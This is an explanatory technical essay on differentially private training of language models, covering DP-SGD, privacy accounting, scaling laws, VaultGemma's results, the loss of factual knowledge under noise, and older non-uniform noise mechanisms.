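# Non-uniform noise in differentially private training of language models

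## What does DP-SGD promise, and how does it work?

Differentially private training puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the resulting neural network. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to every update. This noise is uniform, meaning that it has the same variance for every parameter and is drawn independently at each training step. Language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), lose a good deal of their capability when trained this way. Researchers have therefore looked for non-uniform noise, whose size or correlation differs by parameter direction or training step, that would preserve more capability and still protect the training data.

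Language models can repeat their training data, which is the reason to accept the drawbacks of DP-SGD. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews attacks that recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some rare and sensitive, using only query access. Extraction gets easier as models grow and as a passage appears more often in the data. Attackers have also reconstructed personal information from associations, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on commercial systems to extract memorized text.

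A language model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data by predicting well, without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. So about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives, and only a comparison with unseen text could reveal this. Differential privacy rests on a similar comparison, between the possible outcomes of training with and without a given record, made before anyone attacks the model.

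### The guarantee

Write $\mathcal{M}$ for a randomized procedure, such as a whole training run, and $d$ and $d'$ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in a single record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that introduced DP-SGD in its present form, define the guarantee by comparing two probabilities. Pick any set $S$ of possible outputs. Let $p$ be the chance that running $\mathcal{M}$ on $d$ gives an output in $S$, and $p'$ the chance that running it on $d'$ does. Then $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every choice of $S$,

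$$p \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,p' + \delta .$$

The set $S$ can be any set of models an attacker might care about, such as all those that correctly complete a sentence giving Anna's phone number. Suppose that training without Anna's record produces such a model one time in a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, training on her record can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, plus $\delta$, because it grows exponentially with $\varepsilon$.

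The $\delta$ term is the slack in the privacy guarantee. Trainers set it well below one divided by the number of records, because at around that value a procedure could satisfy the definition while publishing a few randomly chosen people's records outright.

The meaning of "differ in a single record" depends on what counts as a record and what counts as differing. In text, a record might be a token, a sequence, a document or everything one user wrote, and the guarantee covers only the unit the trainer picked. To define differing, Abadi and colleagues add or remove a record. Many recent analyses instead use zero-out, which sets the record's contribution to zero and keeps the dataset's size fixed. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) treats zero-out as equivalent in meaning to adding or removing a record for the usual form of DP-SGD. Swapping one record for another is a stricter test, because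 it both removes the old contribution and adds a new one.

Removing names from the data gives much weaker protection than differential privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how matching "anonymized" medical data against voter rolls identified the Massachusetts governor's records, and how public film ratings identified Netflix subscribers. Differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows, because its bound is a property of the procedure.

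Differential privacy hides one unit's contribution, but it doesn't hide a fact that many units share. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. The finding harms her, but the study would have reached it without her data, so it isn't a leak of her private information in the sense of differential privacy. Similarly, a language model can learn from thousands of emails that a company builds its addresses from first and last names, and then guess the address of an employee who appears nowhere in the data.

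The guarantee also weakens for a secret that appears in several records. If $k$ records contain it, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows even faster. With five records and $\varepsilon = 2$, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The guarantee also doesn't cover earlier stages of training. Privately fine-tuning an ordinary model (continuing its training on a smaller dataset) protects only the fine-tuning data, and whatever the model memorized before is still there. For that reason, Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the start of pretraining.

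### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

DP-SGD builds on a method that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The method computes the true answer to a question about a dataset, then adds random noise scaled to the sensitivity, which is the most that one record could change the answer. For a count of people with a certain disease, the sensitivity is 1. For their total income it is much larger, because one billionaire can change the total by a large amount, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that person's contribution.

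The Gaussian mechanism is the version with bell-curve noise. For a function $f$ with sensitivity $S_f$, it releases $f(d) + \mathcal{N}(0, S_f^2\sigma^2)$. The standard analysis gives $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for $\varepsilon$ below 1 when

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7, so the typical noise is nearly ten times the largest effect any one record could have on the answer. Noise that large would make an answer about ten people useless but would barely affect the accuracy of an answer about ten million. When the answer is a vector, sensitivity is the length of the largest change one record could cause, and every coordinate gets noise with the same standard deviation.

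### One training step

A network learns by gradient descent. Each example's gradient is a vector with one number per parameter. It points in the direction that increases the model's error on that example fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradients have no maximum length, so their sensitivity is unlimited. Abadi and colleagues dealt with this by limiting each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length before combining the gradients.

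1. Draw a random batch. Each of the $N$ records joins independently with probability $q = L/N$, so the batch has $L$ records on average. This is Poisson subsampling.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip: replace $g_i$ by $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C)$. Gradients shorter than the clipping norm $C$ stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length $C$.
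4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate. Here $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by $L$ and update the parameters.

Take a model with two parameters, $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and a batch of three records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
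| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.4). Suppose the noise is (−0.5, 0.7). The noisy sum is then (0.4, 2.1), and dividing by 3 gives (0.13, 0.70). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.013, −0.070).

Now remove record 1. The sum of the other two is (0.3, 0.6), which differs from the earlier sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length exactly 1. Without clipping the difference would have been 5. No record, however strange, can move the clipped sum by more than $C$, and that is what lets the trainer fix the noise in advance. (Swapping one record for another could move it by up to $2C$.)

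Suppose an observer sees only the noisy sum (0.4, 2.1). The bell curve it was drawn from is centred on (0.9, 1.4) if record 1 is in the dataset and on (0.3, 0.6) if it is not. The observed point is about 2.1 times as likely in the first case, which is weak evidence that record 1 was present. Some draws give stronger evidence. When record 1 is present, the ratio exceeds 7.4 about 7% of the time. Gaussian noise sets no upper limit on this ratio, so DP-SGD needs a $\delta$ above zero.

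Choosing batches at random makes the privacy guarantee much stronger. If record 1 had only a 1% chance of joining the batch, the noisy sum (0.4, 2.1) would be 1.1% more likely with the record in the dataset than without it, given the same two other records in the batch. Abadi and colleagues use the general form of this result, called privacy amplification. If each record joins the batch with probability $q$, a step that is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private for the batch is roughly $(q\varepsilon, q\delta)$-private for the whole dataset. The amplification depends on nobody knowing which records were in which batch.

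The 2016 algorithm already allowed a trainer to set a different clipping norm and noise scale for each layer of the network, or to change both during training. The reported experiments used constant values for both.

### Adding up thousands of steps

Each step releases a little information, and a training run has thousands of steps. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the example above is the privacy loss of that outcome, and the losses from successive steps add. For a Gaussian step that always includes a record whose gradient has the full length $C$, the loss is normally distributed with mean $1/(2\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. Over $T$ steps the mean grows in proportion to $T$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, because random deviations in different steps partly cancel. For example, sixteen steps at $\sigma = 4$ leak exactly as much as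 one step at $\sigma = 1$.

Working out the total is the job of a privacy accountant, a program that takes the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps and returns an overall $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The crudest accountant adds the epsilons. Abadi and colleagues built a better one, the moments accountant, which tracks a bound on the logarithm of the moments of the privacy loss. These bounds add from step to step, and only at the end does the accountant convert the total into $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Their example has a 1% sampling rate, $\sigma = 4$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps. Plain addition would give an epsilon in the hundreds. The best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. The training run is identical in all three cases; only the proof about it improves. They also showed that noise of

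$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough, for some constant $c$ and for $\varepsilon$ that is not too large. Halving epsilon costs twice the noise, and so does running four times as many steps.

Accountants have tightened further since then, mostly by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. A tighter proof allows less noise for the same guarantee, a gain that McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) call "free" utility in *JAX-Privacy*, which describes Google's software library for private training. A new noise scheme can therefore look better than DP-SGD simply because its designers used a tighter accountant.

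Further processing of a differentially private output doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, provided that it doesn't use the private data again. This post-processing property follows from the definition because a function of the output lands in a given set exactly when the output itself lands in a corresponding set, and the definition already covers every set. People can therefore query a privately trained model without limit, compress it, or publish its weights. The property also applies during training, so the trainer may smooth, rescale or average the gradients after adding noise. Many proposals for improving on uniform noise rely on this.

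The accountant assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and may have chosen all the other records. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, show that under this assumption, for one pass over shuffled data in $M$ updates, either $\sigma$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$ or the best attack does much better than random guessing. The threshold is 0.27 at a thousand updates and still 0.19 at a million. Below the threshold, with a thousand updates, an attacker can get both error rates down to roughly 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same limit holds for Poisson subsampling up to a constant factor. They attribute it to the worst-case attacker in the definition, not to the algorithm, so a trainer who hides the intermediate updates may well leak less than the accountant reports, though the standard analysis doesn't account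 for this.

### When the batches don't match the proof

Poisson subsampling is awkward on real hardware because it needs random access to huge datasets and produces batches of varying size, so most people shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency but assumed independent sampling in their analysis, and this remained common practice. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi et al., 2024) showed that the privacy guarantees of shuffling and Poisson subsampling can differ substantially, so a reported epsilon may be smaller than the true one. That analysis covered a single pass over the data. Later that year, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar et al., 2024) found substantial gaps over many passes too, and introduced a version of Poisson subsampling that runs at scale.

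That removes most of the justification for shuffling. VaultGemma's trainers sampled batches on the fly, padding or truncating them to a fixed size, and padding made up less than 2% of the total. Poisson subsampling may not be the best method either. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) reports that Shenfeld and Feldman, and Dong and Özgür, have shown that fixing how many times each example takes part, while leaving the timing random, gives a consistently better trade-off between privacy and quality.

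Errors like this are easy to miss. McKenna and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary bug, which makes training go badly, a broken privacy mechanism often makes it go well because the protection is missing.

### Measuring leakage and quality

Attacks can test the privacy guarantee without relying on its proof. In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that, by the definition of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, the attacker's true positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members.

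Canary exposure measures how easily someone could recover a planted secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced it. The tester inserts a random string, the canary, into the training data, then ranks it by how likely the model finds it among all the strings that could have stood in its place:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked in the middle, where chance would put it, has an exposure of 1. The scale depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from different experiments are not directly comparable. Exposure is useful because it can reveal faint traces of memorization. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses rankings of this kind to detect memorization in fine-tuned models that never output the code.

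Exposure also gives a lower bound on epsilon. Jagielski shows that the true epsilon must be at least about $\ln 2 \times (m - 1)$, where $m$ is the median exposure. A median of 5 therefore implies an epsilon of at least 2.8, subject to a correction for sampling error. Testers often plant each canary several times to get a clearer signal, and they must then divide the bound by the number of copies, so ten copies would reduce 2.8 to 0.28. The bound can reveal a false privacy claim but can't confirm a true one, because low exposure may just mean that the attack was poor. McKenna and colleagues note that measured leakage is often far below the theoretical epsilon, and it is impossible to tell from the measurement alone how much of that gap is real safety.

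Researchers usually measure a language model's quality by its perplexity, the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token on text it wasn't trained on. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Many private fine-tuning experiments also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. At rank 8, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. DP-SGD adds noise to every number it trains, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of how many there are. At the same clipping norm and noise multiplier, the noise vector is therefore about one eighth as long with LoRA.

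## How much capability does uniform noise cost?

The cost rises with the size of the model and falls with the size of the batch. Clipping caps each example's gradient at length $C$ however many parameters the model has, so a larger model gets no stronger signal from each example. The noise does grow, because DP-SGD adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter. The squares of these numbers add up, so for a model with $d$ parameters the noise vector's length is very nearly

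$$\sigma\, C \sqrt{d}.$$

VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, and Google trained it with a noise multiplier of 0.614, so the noise in each step had a length of about $0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9}\,C \approx 19{,}400\,C$. The average batch held 517,989 sequences. If all their clipped gradients had the maximum length $C$ and pointed the same way, the noise would be about 4% as long as their sum. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the largest possible sum. Real gradients partly cancel, so the noise is larger relative to their sum than in these estimates.

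A noise vector longer than the gradient doesn't necessarily ruin a training step. Nearly all of its length lies in directions unrelated to the gradient, and it averages out to zero over many steps. The damage comes from curvature. Near a good solution the model's error curves upward in many directions, so a random move away from the solution raises the error whichever way it goes. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the noise raises the error at each step by an average of about

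$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^2 \operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all parameters. Halving the learning rate cuts this penalty to a quarter, but it also halves the progress per step. The model then needs more steps, and more steps require more noise for the same epsilon. Directions in which the error is flat contribute almost nothing to the sum, so $\sqrt{d}$ is only a rough guide to the harm.

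### Scaling laws for private training

The formula depends on the noise through $\sigma/B$, the noise per example in the batch. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio and uses it to predict how well a privately trained model will perform. A scaling law is a fitted relationship that predicts a model's error from quantities such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Developers use such laws to choose a model's size before an expensive training run. The laws for ordinary training lead to poor choices in private training, even when epsilon is very large.

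McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained them at 18 noise levels, and once without noise, for up to 128,000 steps. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, because batches of hundreds of thousands would have taken too much computation. They argued that the privacy noise is usually much larger than the randomness from the choice of examples, so a small batch with a little noise should behave like a huge batch with the noise that its privacy guarantee requires. They expected this shortcut to understate the benefit of large batches, if anything.

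The result is a function that gives the error for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio in the tested range. To plan a run, the trainer fixes a compute budget, a privacy guarantee and a dataset, and lists every combination of model size, batch size and number of steps that uses the whole budget. A privacy accountant calculates the noise for each combination, and the fitted function gives the error. The best combinations need 5 to 100 times less compute than standard configurations to reach about the same quality.

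For the same compute, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model, and the trainer uses the saved compute for larger batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider gap from the same scaling laws, with a best size at $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it.

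More compute doesn't always help, and the formula for the required noise from the previous section explains why. It sets $\sigma$ in proportion to the sampling rate $q = B/N$, where $N$ is the number of records. Dividing by $B$ gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{B} \approx c\,\frac{\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{N\varepsilon}.$$

The batch size cancels out, so where this formula holds, a larger batch needs proportionally more noise and brings no benefit. Only more data, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer steps will lower the ratio. McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern in their fitted laws, where extra compute sometimes barely reduces the error unless the privacy budget or the dataset also grows.

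The formula fails for small batches, where it would let $\sigma$ shrink towards zero. Random sampling makes it unlikely that a given record joins a batch, but when it does, only the noise hides it. A rough calculation with VaultGemma's dataset, number of steps and guarantee puts the required $\sigma$ at about 0.38 for batches of 1,000, compared with 0.61 for batches of 517,989. The smaller batch has 518 times fewer records but needs less than 40% less noise, so its noise-batch ratio is over 300 times higher. In this range, larger batches help a great deal, but weakening the guarantee alone does little, which Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes as diminishing returns from raising epsilon without adding compute or data.

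### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the largest test of these laws. Google used them to choose the model's configuration, after refining the method in three ways. It fitted the best learning rate for each model size and noise level from seven runs, estimated the effect of training length from five separate runs of different lengths, and based the final law on a dense grid of errors calculated from those fitted curves. The final run took 100,000 steps, with an epsilon of at most 2 per 1,024-token sequence. Its training error was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that laws fitted on smaller models can hold at a billion parameters.

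The sequences were kept short for the sake of privacy, because this freed compute for larger batches. The run still processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, enough to train a model with tens of billions of parameters without differential privacy.

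Google first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to Poisson subsampling because it gives the best guarantee for the least noise. The switch added little overhead at this scale. The hardware described in the *VaultGemma* report could process 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per step, about 6,300 more than the average batch. A Poisson batch of this size typically varies by only about 720 sequences, so the system almost never had to discard a sequence.

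The table gives the scores in percent, along with the score expected from guessing. HellaSwag involves choosing the best ending to a passage, the two ARC tests use school science questions, PIQA and SocialIQA test everyday physical and social reasoning, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and TriviaQA has factual questions without answer choices.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
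|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | about 25 |
| PIQA | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 50 |
| SocialIQA | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported | 33 |
| BoolQ | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 62 (always "yes") |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | about 0 |

Google's claim that private training now matches ordinary training from roughly five years earlier is slightly generous. VaultGemma trails GPT-2, which dates from 2019, on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, and it scores about the same as guessing on ARC-Challenge and BoolQ. It clearly beats GPT-2 only on TriviaQA, where it still answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3.

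Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 isn't due to noise, because Google trained Gemma 3 on different data with a newer recipe. It's also unclear how Google tested VaultGemma on HellaSwag, since the model card reports ten worked examples in the prompt and the technical report reports zero. A clean measurement would need a second VaultGemma trained the same way but without clipping or noise, and Google hasn't published one.

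VaultGemma was the largest open language model with fully private pretraining when Google released it in September 2025, and it still appears to be. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses it as its privately pretrained model, alongside three ordinary models with one or two billion parameters.

### Facts suffer most

The TriviaQA gap suggests that noise particularly harms factual knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ended in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics, many about products that didn't exist before 2020. They then prompted the model with the titles and measured the FactScore of the articles it wrote. FactScore is the percentage of claims in the text that are supported by the real article. Another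 language model splits the text into individual claims and checks each one against it.

| Model | FactScore, AI articles | FactScore, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning gained 0.9 at epsilon 16 and nothing at epsilon 8. The 3.9-point gap between ordinary training and epsilon 16 isn't statistically significant on these articles, although the other gaps between ordinary and private fine-tuning are. The differences are small in absolute terms, but private training lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

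Human judges found a larger effect. Five computer science students checked claims from articles on which both the ordinary model and the epsilon-16 model scored at least 50% on FactScore. The source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students' judgments about which claims had support often differed from the automatic checker's results, so the FactScores are approximate.

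The private models filled the gaps with invented material. Given the title AlphaEvolve, the name of a Google DeepMind coding system, the model trained at epsilon 16 wrote an article about a first-person shooter game. The ordinary model also got it wrong, describing a tool for generating molecular structures. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely to appear.

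The results also suggest that perplexity, the usual measure of quality, can be misleading. On many of the science topics, the model trained at epsilon 16 had lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary model but a lower (worse) FactScore. A noise scheme that improves perplexity may therefore not make the model more factually accurate.

Pretraining with privacy costs more. The same test on models that had no further fine-tuning gave these FactScores:

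| Wikipedia articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| General sample | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, but it is a larger model. The science row is the most worrying. VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same on articles written after 2020, which were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's.

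Ramesh and colleagues then asked how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts about fictional places, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At epsilon 13 and 6, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. A GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse.

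The thresholds at looser budgets are less certain. For the pretrained model at epsilon 1,311, the paper gives 30 repetitions per pass in one place and 7 in another.

Differential privacy didn't require this failure. Its guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records that contain a secret, so at epsilon 13 it barely limits what a model may learn from a fact that appears in 60 records. The noise caused the failure, and the experiment's small scale made it severe. The batches held about 64 sequences, so at epsilon 13 the noise-batch ratio was roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. Even for the smallest GPT-2, the noise vector would have been about 100 times as long as the largest possible summed gradient. The test shows how badly uniform noise can perform on a small dataset, but it provides little evidence of how many repetitions a model like VaultGemma needs to learn a fact.

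Ramesh and colleagues tried ANADP, which moves some of the noise away from important parameters, and found no meaningful improvement in factual accuracy. They also dispute the method's privacy proof.

### Fine-tuning starts from a better place

Private fine-tuning reduces capability less than private pretraining because the model already has most of its knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in how accurately GPT-J wrote about topics from its original training data, though the noise did interfere with learning new facts. LoRA also lets the trainer update far fewer parameters, which shortens the noise vector. However, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the original training data.

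The loss of capability can be small in code completion. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned Mellum, a four-billion-parameter code model, on JetBrains' internal code. They used LoRA at rank 8 and an epsilon of about 30. The non-private version trained on 8 million examples, but the private one trained on 80,000 because its training stopped when the privacy budget ran out.

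| Model | ChrF++ (text overlap with the correct code) | Longest match | Rating by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.35 | 0.532 | 0.676 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.26 | 0.643 | 0.753 |
| Private fine-tuning | 74.78 | 0.613 | 0.730 |

Private fine-tuning kept 92% of the gain in ChrF++, and the gap is within the margin of error. It kept only 70% to 73% of the gain on the other two measures, where the gap is several times the reported error. This is still a good result with a hundredth of the data. These results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from noise and how much from having fewer examples.

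The privacy is harder to assess. An epsilon of 30 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about $10^{13}$, so the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless. Grigorenko and colleagues instead measure privacy with a membership inference attack. They score it by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell substantially, from 0.901 for the ordinary model to 0.606 for the private one, but the private model still leaks some information about which examples it was trained on, and a stronger attack might find more.

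Tasks like code completion survive the noise when new facts don't, probably because conventions in a company's code recur across thousands of examples and their gradients reinforce each other. A detail about one product may appear in only two or three articles. Differential privacy has to suppress a detail that appears in only one record, but uniform noise also suppresses many that appear in dozens.

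### How far can the noise come down?

Better accounting can lower the noise a little, but the threshold that Ertan and van Dijk proved, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$ for one pass over the data in $M$ updates, limits how far. Their proof uses an attacker who knows the clipped gradients of all the other records, subtracts these from each noisy update, and measures what is left along the direction of the target record's gradient. Dividing by the size of the noise gives $M$ random numbers from a standard bell curve, with $1/\sigma$ added to one of them if the target was in the data.

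The largest of $M$ such random numbers rarely goes much above $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. If $1/\sigma$ is larger than that, the attacker can guess that the record was present whenever any number exceeds $1/\sigma$. With a thousand updates, this rule raises a false alarm at most 11% of the time and misses the record at most half the time. Under Poisson subsampling, the record has about a 37% chance of never joining a batch during the pass, in which case nothing leaks. This reduces the attacker's guaranteed advantage to about 63% of its value under shuffling, but the noise threshold stays the same.

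Noise at the threshold already harms accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in batches of 128 with $\sigma = 0.29$. After 25 passes over the data, its accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 82.2% without noise or clipping. A text classifier with 136 million parameters, which sorted news stories by topic, fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. Poisson subsampling gave similar accuracies, so shuffling has no real accuracy advantage to make up for its weaker privacy guarantee. Larger batches helped, as the scaling laws predict, and the image classifier reached 61.9% with batches of 512.

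These runs provided almost no formal privacy. The image classifier's epsilon was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. However, the experiments probably overstate the loss of accuracy, because Ertan and van Dijk tuned the learning rate and other optimizer settings without noise and kept them when they added it. McKenna and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as noise increases.

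VaultGemma's noise multiplier is 0.61, nearly three times the threshold of about 0.22 for its roughly 25,000 updates per pass. The bound doesn't explain all of this noise, because the threshold only marks where privacy clearly fails, and a guarantee as strict as VaultGemma's needs more than that.

Because the limit comes from the worst-case attacker, a model trained with less noise may still resist a realistic one. The JetBrains model, for example, trained for about 156 updates with a $\sigma$ of 0.27, below the threshold of 0.31 for that many updates. A worst-case attacker could therefore do much better than guessing, but Grigorenko and colleagues' attacker, who could query the finished model and compare it with the public original, reached an AUC of only 0.606.

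The proof also depends only on the noise along the target record's gradient. Noise in other directions does nothing to stop this attack, but DP-SGD adds it because a record's gradient could point in any direction and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

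## When does unequal noise still protect privacy?

Unequal noise protects a record if it is large enough in every direction the record could move the result. Directions in which the record can move the result only slightly need little noise. The idea of matching noise to the possible changes is older than DP-SGD and comes from work on answering statistical questions about private databases.

### Fitting noise to the questions

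*Optimizing Linear Counting Queries Under Differential Privacy* (Li, Hay and colleagues, 2009) starts with the inefficiency of answering the same question twice. One person can change both answers, so the sensitivity doubles and each answer needs twice the noise. Averaging the two answers removes some of that noise, but the result is still about 1.4 times as noisy as a single answer.

The matrix mechanism adds noise to the answers to a different set of questions, then uses those noisy answers to calculate the ones the analyst wanted. Suppose an analyst wants the sizes of 1,024 groups of people and of the whole population. If the mechanism counts only the groups, each person affects one count, but the total adds up 1,024 separate noises and is 32 times as noisy as one group's count. The mechanism can instead count the whole population, its two halves, its four quarters and so on down to the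 groups. Each person then affects 11 counts, so each count needs 11 times the noise, but the total comes from a single count and is 11 times as noisy instead of 32. The group sizes become less accurate, so the best choice depends on which answers matter most.

The noise in the final answers is unequal and correlated across answers. The privacy proof is still short because the mechanism adds equal noise to the answers to the questions it chose, and everything after that is post-processing.

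The K-norm mechanism, which Hardt and Talwar (2009) introduced in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, fits the noise to the changes one person can cause. Suppose the answers to $d$ questions form a vector, and let $K$ be the set of all changes one person could make to that vector. Let $\lVert z\rVert_K$ be the factor by which $K$ must be scaled to reach a point $z$. The mechanism adds noise $z$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_K}$. One person changes the answers by a vector in $K$, which changes $\lVert z\rVert_K$ by at most 1 and the density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$.

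For $d$ random questions about a population with $n$ types of people, this reduces the error from about $d\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ to about $d\sqrt{\log(n/d)}/\varepsilon$. With 1,000 questions and 100,000 types, the error falls roughly fifteenfold, ignoring constant factors. The shape of the noise depends on the questions and not on the database, a condition that also matters in language model training.

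### The rule for Gaussian noise

*Differential Privacy for Functions and Functional Data* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2012) proved a similar result for Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD uses. The noise is described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its diagonal holds the noise variance of each parameter, and its other entries describe how the noise in different parameters varies together.

Let $v$ be the change that one record makes to the true result. An observer who sees the noisy result can multiply it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the matrix that divides each direction by the standard deviation of its noise. The observer can also undo this step, so it neither adds nor destroys information about the record. Afterwards the noise is uniform with standard deviation 1, and the record's effect has length

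$$m(v) = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v} = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{s_i^2}},$$

where the second form applies when the noise is independent across parameters, with standard deviation $s_i$ in parameter $i$. This is the Mahalanobis length of $v$, meaning its length after dividing each direction by its noise.

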